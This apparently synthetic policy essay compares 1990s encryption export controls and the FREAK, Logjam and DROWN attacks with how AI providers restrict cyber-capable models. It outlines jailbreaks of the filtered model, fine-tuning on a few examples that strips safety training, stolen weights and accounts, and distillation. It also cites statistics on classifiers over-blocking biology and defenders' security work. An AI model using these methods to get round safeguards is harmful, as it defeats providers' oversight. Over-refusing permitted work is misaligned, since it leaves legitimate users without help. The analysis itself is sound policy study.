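Lotus Notes, IBM's email and document program, used a more ingenious compromise. By the mid-1990s its foreign customers no longer trusted 40-bit keys. Ray Ozzie, who developed Notes, said, "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). Under the deal, the International Edition of Notes 4 could use 64-bit keys as long as the US government could easily learn 24 of the bits.

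*Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, a Lotus technical paper (posted by Kaufman, 1996), describes the scheme used in Notes. For each message, the program chose a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public RSA key supplied by the government, and attached the result to the message. An ordinary eavesdropper had to search all 64 bits. The government could unlock the 24 with its private key and search only the remaining 40, which is about 17 million times less work. This gave the NSA a 24-bit advantage over other attackers, while key length alone could give it at most a few bits.

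Lotus also had to stop users from deleting the attached field. The recipient's copy of Notes had the message key and the government's public key, so it could recreate the field and reject a message if the attached version did not match. Removing the field therefore required modifying the software at both ends. The program also mixed random padding into the field and sent the padding, encrypted, to the recipient. Without the padding, an eavesdropper could have found the 24 bits in 17 million guesses and then faced the same 40-bit search as the government.

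The scheme depended on one private key staying secret for as long as the messages mattered. Kaufman said the encryption software Lotus had licensed could handle RSA keys of at most 760 bits, so the government's key cannot have been longer. Academic researchers factored a 768-bit RSA number in 2009. From then on, a well-funded outsider could have worked out the government's private key and used it to reduce every stored International Edition message to 40-bit strength.

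Swedish users learned of the arrangement from the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* on 18 November 1997. *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden* (Dull, 1997) passes on an English translation of the report. Notes had 400,000 to 500,000 users in Sweden, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax officials and staff of the defence department. The department's head of data security, Jan Karlsson, had not known about the American access. Lotus could not tell the reporters which US agencies held the key or what rules applied to its use. The security chief of SKF, a Swedish manufacturer, complained that the Americans acted as if no crooks worked in their own agencies. About 60 companies surveyed by a Swedish business association firmly opposed depositing keys in the United States.

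Kaufman (1999) later protested on a cryptography mailing list that the key had never been secret. Lotus had announced it in a press release at a cryptography conference in January 1996, and Kaufman had described it in a talk. He added that the product protected foreign buyers against the NSA as well as anything else an American company could legally export, and protected them much better against everyone else. Kaufman was right on both points, but the customers who needed to know, such as a parliament's staff, were the least likely to read the press release. They learned about the weakness from a newspaper, when thousands of them already depended on the product.

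### How the leftover code broke in 2015 and 2016

Export-grade encryption did its greatest measurable harm after the rules had gone. Browser and server makers had little reason to remove the weak encryption options in 2000, since some visitors still had old software and a weak connection seemed better than none. Researchers later showed, in three attacks published within a year of each other, that a modern browser and a modern server could both support strong encryption and still end up with 1990s protection.

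FREAK, an attack announced on 3 March 2015, requires an attacker who can alter traffic between a browser and a website, for example by controlling a public wireless network. The browser asks for a normal RSA connection. The attacker changes this to a request for export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its permanent key to prove that it is genuine. A browser should reject a short key it did not request, but because of bugs, Apple's software, OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library) and several other products accepted it. The browser then encrypts the connection's secret with the short key. An attacker who has split that key into its two prime factors can read the secret, and then read or change the rest of the traffic.

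Splitting the key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing, too slow to repeat for each visitor. But Apache, a common web server program, generated one export key when it started and reused it until someone restarted it, so an attacker could split the key once and use it against many connections. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website, which was hosted by Akamai, an outside company. The websites of the White House, the US tax agency and the FBI's tip line were also vulnerable.

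Logjam followed in May 2015 and did not need a browser bug. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides calculate with a large shared prime number. Export rules had limited that prime to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues explain in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019) that the server signs the prime but not the name of the cipher suite. An attacker can therefore ask the server for the export suite, relabel its answer as an ordinary one and pass it to the browser. The signature is still valid, so the browser accepts the short prime.

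The attacker must then solve a hard mathematical problem before the connection times out. Most of the work depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92 per cent of the popular sites that supported the export suite, because those primes came with Apache and an add-on module. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime. After that, they could break a connection in about 70 seconds, and they kept Firefox from timing out by sending warning messages that reset its timer.

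*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) used an old version of SSL that browsers had almost entirely abandoned. The researchers first recorded about 1,000 modern connections in which the browser had encrypted a secret with the site's RSA key. They altered one of these encrypted secrets so that it might pass as a message in the old protocol, then sent it to any server that used the same RSA key, asking for a 40-bit export cipher. The old protocol makes the server answer at once, using a key that it derives from the decrypted message. With an export cipher, only 40 bits of that key are secret, so an attacker can find them by trying every value.

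When a server receives an invalid message, it substitutes a random value to hide that the message was invalid. The attacker can get around this by sending the same message twice. If the answers agree, the message was valid, and each valid message reveals a little more about the original secret. After about 40,000 connections, the attacker can read one of the 1,000 recorded sessions. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours for $440. The attack includes a step of trying every possible key, which would have been impossible with a 128-bit cipher. They also found a variant that exploited bugs in OpenSSL and took under a minute.

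All three groups scanned the internet to estimate how many servers were vulnerable. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) describes daily tests of whether every HTTPS server (a server that offers encrypted web pages) at a public internet address accepted export RSA. In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues tested the same range of addresses and the million most visited sites for export Diffie-Hellman. In January and February 2016, Aviram and colleagues scanned eight network ports used for web pages and email. They counted a server as vulnerable if its RSA key also appeared on any machine that supported the old protocol, since an attacker could use that machine instead.

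| Attack | Leftover from the export rules | All HTTPS servers | HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates | HTTPS sites among the million most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit RSA keys | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | 40-bit ciphers | 33% | 22% | 25% |

These percentages are shares of servers that were vulnerable, and none of the scans counted victims. FREAK also needed a faulty browser, and in the first two attacks the attacker had to be positioned between the victim and the site. Only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers supported the old protocol that DROWN exploited. About half of the servers in the DROWN figure were vulnerable only because they shared keys with a server that supported it. OpenSSL also let a visitor force the use of export ciphers on a server whose owner had explicitly disabled them.

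The government weakened these keys so that only an agency like the NSA could break them, but within two decades researchers could do it for about the price of a meal for two. Green concludes that encryption backdoors always come back to hurt their makers and are never worth having. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because officials could have asked companies to remove the weak suites when they lifted the rules in 2000, and companies could have removed them without being asked. A drafter who permits a weaker version should set its removal date at the start, while someone is still responsible for it.

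Later Censys scans show that repair depended heavily on who had to make it. Among servers with trusted certificates, the vulnerable share fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent. Most of these servers seem to have belonged to Akamai and similar companies, which deliver pages for many sites and could change their settings centrally. Among the million most popular sites, the vulnerable share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent.

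### One model, two products

Anthropic used the two-version scheme when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Fable differs from Mythos only in its classifiers, which detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. Vetted defenders got Mythos with the cybersecurity classifiers off.

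Fable's users therefore gave up much less than the buyers of export-grade browsers, who had 40-bit protection for nearly everything they did. A foreign accountant or chemist-turned-programmer loses nothing unless a classifier wrongly flags their work, but a foreign security team loses the part of the product it most wants. The arrangement resembles Server-Gated Cryptography, because in both the full ability is already present and a check decides who may use it. However, Anthropic runs its check on its own servers, while the browser's check ran on the customer's machine, where a skilled user could study and alter it.

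The June order departed from this scheme, because for four days selected American organisations could use the stronger Mythos while nobody could use Fable. A government copying the encryption compromise would have left Fable, the weaker product, on sale.

Anthropic has kept the two-version arrangement through versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists both November models at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, so the stronger version is not rationed by price. Mythos's score on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, rose from 61.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 76.3 per cent in 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a Mozilla engineer as saying that the new version had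 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws in Firefox.

### How well the safeguards hold

Short keys fail predictably. Anyone could work out how much computing it took to break a 40-bit key and how quickly that would become easier, and breaking one key exposed only the traffic encrypted with it. Nobody can calculate in advance how much effort a jailbreak will take. Finding one might take months or a single afternoon, and once it is published, anyone can use it until the provider reacts.

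The provider can react quickly, though. Anthropic deployed a classifier for the technique behind the June order within three weeks, and every Fable user got it at once. Website owners had to remove export suites one by one, and many had not done so fifteen years after the rules changed. Fable's customers have no old copies with outdated safeguards, so there is less risk of another attack like Logjam as long as the weights stay with the company.

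Before the June launch, Anthropic had several kinds of test done:

- It ran hacking evaluations on Fable with the classifiers on, and Fable made no progress at all. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these runs, so they show only that the classifiers recognise hacking when the user is not hiding it.
- An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them.
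- An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task, and could restart or go back whenever Fable blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple ones, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic tasks.
- Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any request, and found none. The British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

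Amazon's researchers got past the filters within two days of the launch. This does not contradict the 1,000 hours of testing, because Anthropic says their technique was narrow. But it shows why a government should ask exactly what a jailbreak test looked for. A company can truthfully report that nobody found a universal method while several narrow ones remain undiscovered, and a narrow one is enough for an attacker with a single target.

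Percentages such as the 99 per cent that Anthropic reported for its July classifier also need careful reading. If each attempt at a jailbreak had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on stored traffic to catch such attackers, and says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. An attacker who needs only one exploit may get it before being detected, particularly if they spread their attempts across many accounts.

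### What defenders lose

Safeguards also block defenders, because a request to test a company's own network looks much like a request to break into someone else's. In June, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin so that it could release Fable sooner. The safeguards interrupted fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that average covers all uses of Fable. If three sessions in 100 involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5 per cent. To measure the effect on defenders, a drafter would need the rate among security professionals.

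The July classifier made matters worse for a while. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes users finding that the returned model blocked basic biology questions and was more restrictive on coding tasks. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate requests, and adjusted the filters over the following months. In early testing across its chat, coding and office products, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1. Pogorelec reports a drop of about 60 per cent for cybersecurity and about 40 per cent for biology.

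Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks it removed were mistakes, which is plausible given how cautious the June settings were. But a company could also reduce the number of blocks by letting more dangerous requests through, so a lower count alone cannot confirm Anthropic's claim. Confirming it would require measuring, in the same tests, how many harmful requests get past the filters and how many harmless ones the filters stop.

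Fable 5.2 still refuses penetration testing and exploit writing for all users. Defenders who need that help can apply for Mythos or, if their employer is an enterprise customer, use Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service. The service also watches for new flaws as the code changes and tracks repairs. Much like bank customers under Server-Gated Cryptography, its users benefit from the strong version through a service that someone else controls. A small foreign hospital with no enterprise contract and no security team to vet gets answers from Opus 4.8.

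A weaker version probably burdens honest users more than attackers. Someone planning to break into a bank won't hesitate to violate a provider's terms of use, and may spend weeks looking for a jailbreak. A security engineer who tried the same thing could lose their account and perhaps their job. Weak encryption keys did not have this uneven effect, because an export-grade browser gave honest shoppers and money launderers the same 40-bit keys.

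The number of models that need a weaker public version is also growing. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, rediscovered 81.3 per cent of the 1,829 known flaws in the company's CVE Rediscovery test, compared with 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model. Anthropic now lists Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 among the models whose advanced hacking abilities customers must apply to use. Customers without approval therefore get a weaker version of even the everyday model, and a government that relied on this compromise would have to trust the same kind of filter on far more products, which far more people use.

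## Preventing leaks through published code, open weights and stolen access

Selling a weaker version abroad works only while the strong version stays with approved customers. Strong encryption spread abroad mainly because people published it. A cyber-capable AI model can spread the same way, but people can also steal its weights, use an approved customer's account, or train a rival model on its answers.

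### PGP

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. The US Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages, and Zimmermann wanted to get the program into circulation before the bill could pass. In June a friend uploaded it to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, and copies soon reached other countries.

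The first version of PGP used a weak cipher of Zimmermann's own design. Volunteers in several countries helped replace it with IDEA, a 128-bit-key cipher that two researchers in Zurich had published. They released version 2.0 from outside the United States in September 1992. Americans then imported the stronger program, and they didn't need a licence to do so.

US Customs began investigating Zimmermann in early 1993, on the theory that posting a program where foreigners could read it amounted to exporting a munition. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. They would have had to prove that Zimmermann meant to export the program, even though someone else had uploaded it.

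From 1994, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to distribute the encryption program PGP lawfully by offering downloads only to people who declared that they were in the United States or Canada and promised not to export it. Copies still turned up on European sites, since one person who broke the promise could supply everyone else.

PGP's supporters could legally export its code in printed books because officials did not require licences for printed source code, the text that programmers write before a computer converts it into a runnable program. In 1995 MIT's university press published PGP's code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Zimmermann's company then printed the code of version 5.0 in twelve volumes, totalling more than 6,000 pages. In 1997 more than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting errors. This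 produced a legal foreign copy of a program that the company could not have emailed abroad without a licence. When the Commerce Department took over encryption controls in December 1996, it left printed code exempt but reserved the right, which it never used, to control code printed for scanning.

### Published algorithms and free software

Foreign programmers could often write their own version of an American encryption program from a published description. The US government published its DES cipher in 1977 for banks and agencies to use, and anyone abroad could write software from the same document. RSA Data Security kept its RC4 cipher secret until someone anonymously posted the code to the cypherpunks mailing list in September 1994. The export rules had allowed RC4 abroad only with 40-bit keys, but a programmer with the code could choose any length.

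Netscape published the specification of SSL because other companies had to build compatible products. Eric Young, an Australian programmer, used it to write SSLeay, a free version with full-length keys, which later became OpenSSL. Another free program, Fortify, let users enable the 128-bit ciphers that the export edition of Netscape's browser already contained but was restricted from offering.

A competent programmer can implement a cipher at full strength from a published description of a few pages. Reproducing an AI model from a paper on how it was trained also takes the data, the chips and the money. Publishing a model's weights matters much more than publishing the method, because the weights contain the results of that expensive training.

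### Source code in court

Three Americans challenged the encryption rules, arguing that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed at the back. The department said that the book needed no licence but that a floppy disk containing the same code was a munition. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington held that the law barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List.

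The judge also rejected Karn's speech claim, though he assumed that the code and its explanatory comments counted as speech. He applied the Supreme Court's test for conduct that also expresses ideas, such as burning a draft card. The government may restrict such conduct if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and goes no further than necessary. The judge thought the rule met the test because officials objected to what the disk could do, not to any opinion on it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, and no court reached a final ruling on Karn's claims.

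Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and the source code of Snuffle, his encryption method. The government said he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. They applied to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse on broad national-security grounds, and there was no deadline for applications they referred to the president.

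The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. According to the summary of Fletcher's opinion, it protected encryption software "in its source code form" and as cryptographers use it. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a case note from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, stresses that the court did not treat all software as expression. The panel did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was mostly conduct, because the code's main purpose is to make a computer encrypt.

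The ruling never took effect either. Barnes Richardson, a trade-law firm, notes that the lower court's order against the rules was on hold during the government's appeal. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* that a larger panel of the court's judges would rehear the case, and the court withdrew Fletcher's opinion. Commerce loosened the rules before any rehearing. Bernstein challenged the new version, and in October 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat".

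Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter containing one program, but not the program in electronic form. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code is mainly functional and only occasionally expressive. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Because the export rules had changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones were lawful.

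Of these cases, only Junger's produced an appeals ruling that stood. The court held that source code is speech but left the government room to restrict it, so the cases do not prove that the government cannot control code, though people often cite them as proof.

### The exemption for public source code

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let anyone post publicly available encryption source code of any key length on the internet without a licence or prior review, as long as users owed no fee for building it into products. The publisher had to send the government the code or its web address by the time of posting. Knowingly sending the code to an embargoed country still required a licence, but putting it on an open website did not count as doing so. In October 2000 the department extended the exemption to programs compiled from such code, if they were also free. Since 2021 publishers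 have not had to notify the government if their software uses standard cryptography.

The pending lawsuits probably helped bring about the exemption, though software companies had also been pressing for change. Officials gave up little, because PGP and SSLeay had been freely available abroad for years. The notices still gave them some of the market information they had got from the old licences, and they no longer had to decide what people could publish.

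### Published weights and attack tools

Publishing an AI model's weights resembles posting the encryption program PGP online, since nobody can recall the copies. It also makes the model's safeguards easy to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. Britain's AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples for a few minutes could remove safeguards from open-weight models. The ten-example method also worked on a hosted model that customers could train further, so customers can remove safeguards through such a service even when the provider keeps the weights.

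Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored channels. Most of the paper's evidence concerns chip smuggling and office workers using banned chatbots, so we can infer little from it about defenders who need a hacking model. The argument is stronger for people left without a hosted model by a restriction. If a security team downloads an open-weight model instead, no provider can see how the team uses it, and the same is true of any criminal who downloads it.

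People also publish tools that work with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes free attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which organise a model's work through the steps of an intrusion. Booz Allen argued, when discussing testing, that the software around a model can add a great deal to what it can do. Restricting the strongest model does not stop anyone from connecting such a framework to a weaker one. Anthropic found that hackers ranging from a Russian espionage group to lone criminals had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Vetting and filters may have worked, or the attackers may have done well enough without the restricted models. Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse.

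People can share finished exploits without sharing a model. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that in mid-2026 an anonymous researcher calling themselves Bikini published working attack code for more than a dozen unpatched flaws in 15 software projects, including the Linux kernel, without warning the developers. Anyone could use the code immediately, and an export rule written for models would not have covered it.

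### What a court might make of published weights

American export rules do not normally cover published software and technology, and the abandoned 2025 control on model weights excluded open-weight models. To control open weights, the Commerce Department would have to write an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it once did for encryption software. A US developer could then challenge the rule with the arguments used in the encryption cases. Commerce could not, in practice, enforce the rule against developers abroad.

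Fletcher's reasoning does not apply easily to model weights. Cryptographers write source code partly so that colleagues can read it, but nobody writes weights by hand or can learn much by reading trillions of numbers. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can test, alter and study the model, and that readers need software to understand many kinds of protected material. The comparison of code to a musical score in Junger's case helps the developer a little, but musicians can read a score directly.

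The closest later ruling suggests that a court could treat model weights as partly speech and still uphold a restriction on publishing them. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York considered a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that computer code, including object code, can be speech. But it upheld an order forbidding the site to post the program or link to it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

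The government would still have to prove, as the Sixth Circuit said in Junger's case, that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it. That would be hard if equally capable weights were already on a foreign website. The government would have a much better case if the restricted model were well ahead of every freely available one.

Procedure could matter just as much. A rule that let officials refuse publication on any national-security ground, with no deadline and no appeal to a court, would invite the objection that Fletcher accepted. A narrower rule would name the ability that triggers review, set a short time limit and let the developer go to court. A judge might still strike it down, but not for the reasons that persuaded the panel in 1999.

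### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model gets much the same thing as someone who downloads an open one. The best-known leaks so far have come through trusted recipients. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. These models were much less capable than Mythos, but the leaks show that a recipient's promise does little to protect a file that is easy to copy.

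The size of a large model's weights gives some protection against theft. An intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights in a little over six hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, copying them would take about 32 days. A written answer is only a few kilobytes long, so a strict limit need not slow ordinary customers much. A comparable limit would not have kept PGP from leaving the country, because it was small enough to fit on a floppy disk.

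Owners can also keep the weights encrypted except inside protected parts of a chip, as Gomes recommends. They can give fewer staff access to the files and require two people to approve any copy. None of this protects against an employee who legitimately controls the systems, or against a flaw in the protective software, which a model good at finding flaws might itself discover. Running the model in an allied country protects that ally from being cut off, but creates another copy to guard.

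### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Stealing an account is easier than stealing weights. A handful of people in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, reportedly began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked in a breach of Mercor, an AI training company.

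Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The rest of the account comes from Bloomberg's sources, who said the group had not used the model for attacks. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that the group had asked only for simple tasks such as making websites. The group lost access after two weeks, according to AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That fear is reasonable, but Lindner offered no evidence.

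The reports about South Korea are harder to assess. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one anonymous source who said officials imposed the June order partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Days later, Wired identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as a company whose access the White House had asked Anthropic to end over alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, relaying Wired's account, said Anthropic complied at once. The two reports may describe the same concern, because SK Telecom had received Mythos legitimately in the June expansion of Project Glasswing.

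Officials told the *Washington Post* that they had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic had then reported admitting about 50 more but took several days to name them, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. The administration began reviewing export controls during that delay and then found the Korean company among the additions. Two White House officials said the review had started weeks before the order, as Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports. If so, Amazon's warning about Fable triggered the order but was not its only cause.

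SK Telecom says it has no ties to China and that the anonymous claims lack verified facts, but its filings show small ties: about $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024, seven employees there, and a remaining stake in a joint venture with the state-owned operator China Unicom. Affiliates of its parent, SK Group, have much larger Chinese investments. None of these accounts contains evidence that SK Telecom let anyone in China use Mythos. Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, which quotes Wired at length, reports that Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access in their talks about the Fable jailbreak and the export controls, and that the formal order did not mention SK Telecom.

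A test based on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, like the one in the November 2026 chip rule, would have cleared SK Telecom, because SK Group is South Korean. If drafters are worried about a customer's Chinese investments, they have to specify how large a stake is too large. Officials should also check customers before access begins, because cutting off an ally's main telephone company is much more awkward than quietly refusing it beforehand.

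### Accounts for sale

Restricted users can also buy access on a grey market. Uren describes one that sells Chinese customers access to American models, which their makers do not offer in China. Dealers open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and pass requests through servers that hide where they came from. They forge identity documents, and if a provider demands a live check, some travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete it. Customers can pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because dealers exploit free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations.

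Criminals also steal the digital keys that let a company's software use a model. Anthropic describes a hacker who stole one and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief appears to the provider as the paying customer, so checking identity when an account opens does not help.

Providers can make a stolen login less useful by issuing keys that expire quickly and work only from a customer's own network, and by giving each person a separate login. They can also look for sudden changes in an account's behaviour, which is practical for a few hundred Mythos customers whose normal work the provider can learn. For Fable's much larger public user base, the provider has to rely mainly on automated checks for abuse and ask the users of suspicious accounts to prove who they are.

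### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies part of a model's ability without copying its weights. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but rivals are also tempted to distill them because the answers cost far less than developing the ability from scratch.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was continuing its attempts (Defense One, 2026). By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them. The table's last column gives the daily average for each count.

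| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

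These figures come from Anthropic, which wants the US government to penalise the laboratories. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, so part of the traffic served customers as well as training. Even so, the totals are large enough that some competitors probably use distillation routinely to train their models.

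Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous hacking ability even when few of the exchanges concern hacking, because hacking ability improves along with general reasoning. Mythos's hacking skill arose in much the same way. This kind of distillation is hard to prevent, since a filter that blocks questions about exploits still lets ordinary programming questions through. The original model's safeguards do not transfer to the copy.

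Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos by September. Vetting probably helps, because a distiller cannot hide thousands of false accounts among a few hundred known organisations. But a rival can distil other models instead. Zhipu tried to extract hacking ability from Fable and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A restriction aimed at distillation would therefore have to cover every model strong enough to be worth copying.

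Providers now look for patterns that link accounts to one organisation, ban those accounts together and show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Laboratories that buy recorded conversations from resellers can avoid some of these measures because they need no accounts of their own. The government has been slower to act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would list companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. A committee advanced the bill in April 2026, and a day later the White House promised in a memo to work with American companies on the problem, according to PBS (2026). Uren expects such measures to have limited effect while the grey market stays profitable. The administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back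 to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

### What a provider can take back

Governments cannot control PGP or open weights once they are published, because no court order can remove the copies from foreign computers. They can still control a hosted model, as the June shutdown showed within hours.

Switching off a hosted model does not recover what it has already produced, though. An intruder who has used Mythos to write an exploit still has the exploit after the account is closed, and a laboratory that has saved millions of answers can keep training on them. The provider also has to notice the intruder before it can act. It reportedly took two weeks to end the Discord group's access, and one thief used a stolen key for three weeks. Rules that rely on withdrawing a model should therefore require providers to keep usage records and report suspicious access quickly.

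## Estimating how long a restriction lasts before foreign products replace it

Even without leaks or stolen logins, a country can lose its lead if a foreign developer builds a comparable product. In the 1990s, officials and software companies counted foreign encryption products to argue about how soon this would happen. AI models are easier to compare because testers can give each one the same hacking tasks. Recent open-weight models have matched closed ones roughly four to seven months after the closed ones came out.

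### Four surveys of foreign encryption

The Software Publishers Association, which had negotiated the 40-bit agreement of 1992, wanted to show Congress that American rules mainly held back American companies, so it had Trusted Information Systems, a Maryland computer-security firm, compile a list of foreign encryption products on sale. The firm relied largely on what makers and sellers told it, and ordered some of the programs to confirm that anyone could buy them. In October 1993 its president, Stephen Walker, told a House subcommittee that the list included 264 products from 21 countries, and that 123 of them used DES.

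The Commerce Department and the NSA published their own study in January 1996. It focused on sales and quality and did not count foreign products as Walker had. It drew on reports about the software market in individual countries and on NSA analysts' examination of a sample of foreign programs. The officials concluded that export controls had so far had little effect on American companies' large share of the general software market, but they reported that customers in many countries considered exportable American encryption unsatisfactory. Some foreign programs protected data less well than their makers advertised, but the officials accepted that misleading claims could still cost American companies sales.

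Lance Hoffman's team at George Washington University later extended Walker's list with a researcher from Network Associates, which sold PGP and had bought Walker's firm. In June 1999 they reported 805 foreign products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany and Canada. At least 167 products, about a fifth of the total, used ciphers stronger than DES, such as Triple DES and IDEA. The team judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

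Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in 2016, when American officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages. Schneier asked readers of his blog and newsletter to send in encryption products. They counted 865 from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. They did not test whether the products were secure.

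The use of foreign encryption grew enormously between 1999 and 2016, even though the last two surveys found a third fewer foreign encryption products in 2016 than in 1999. Encryption had moved into phones, browsers and messaging apps with hundreds of millions of users, and a survey counts each of those as one product. The surveyors also searched in different ways. A product count gives a program with twelve users the same weight as one with twelve million, and it counts two products that share the same faulty code twice. The surveys do show that by 1993 a determined foreign buyer could get DES without American help.

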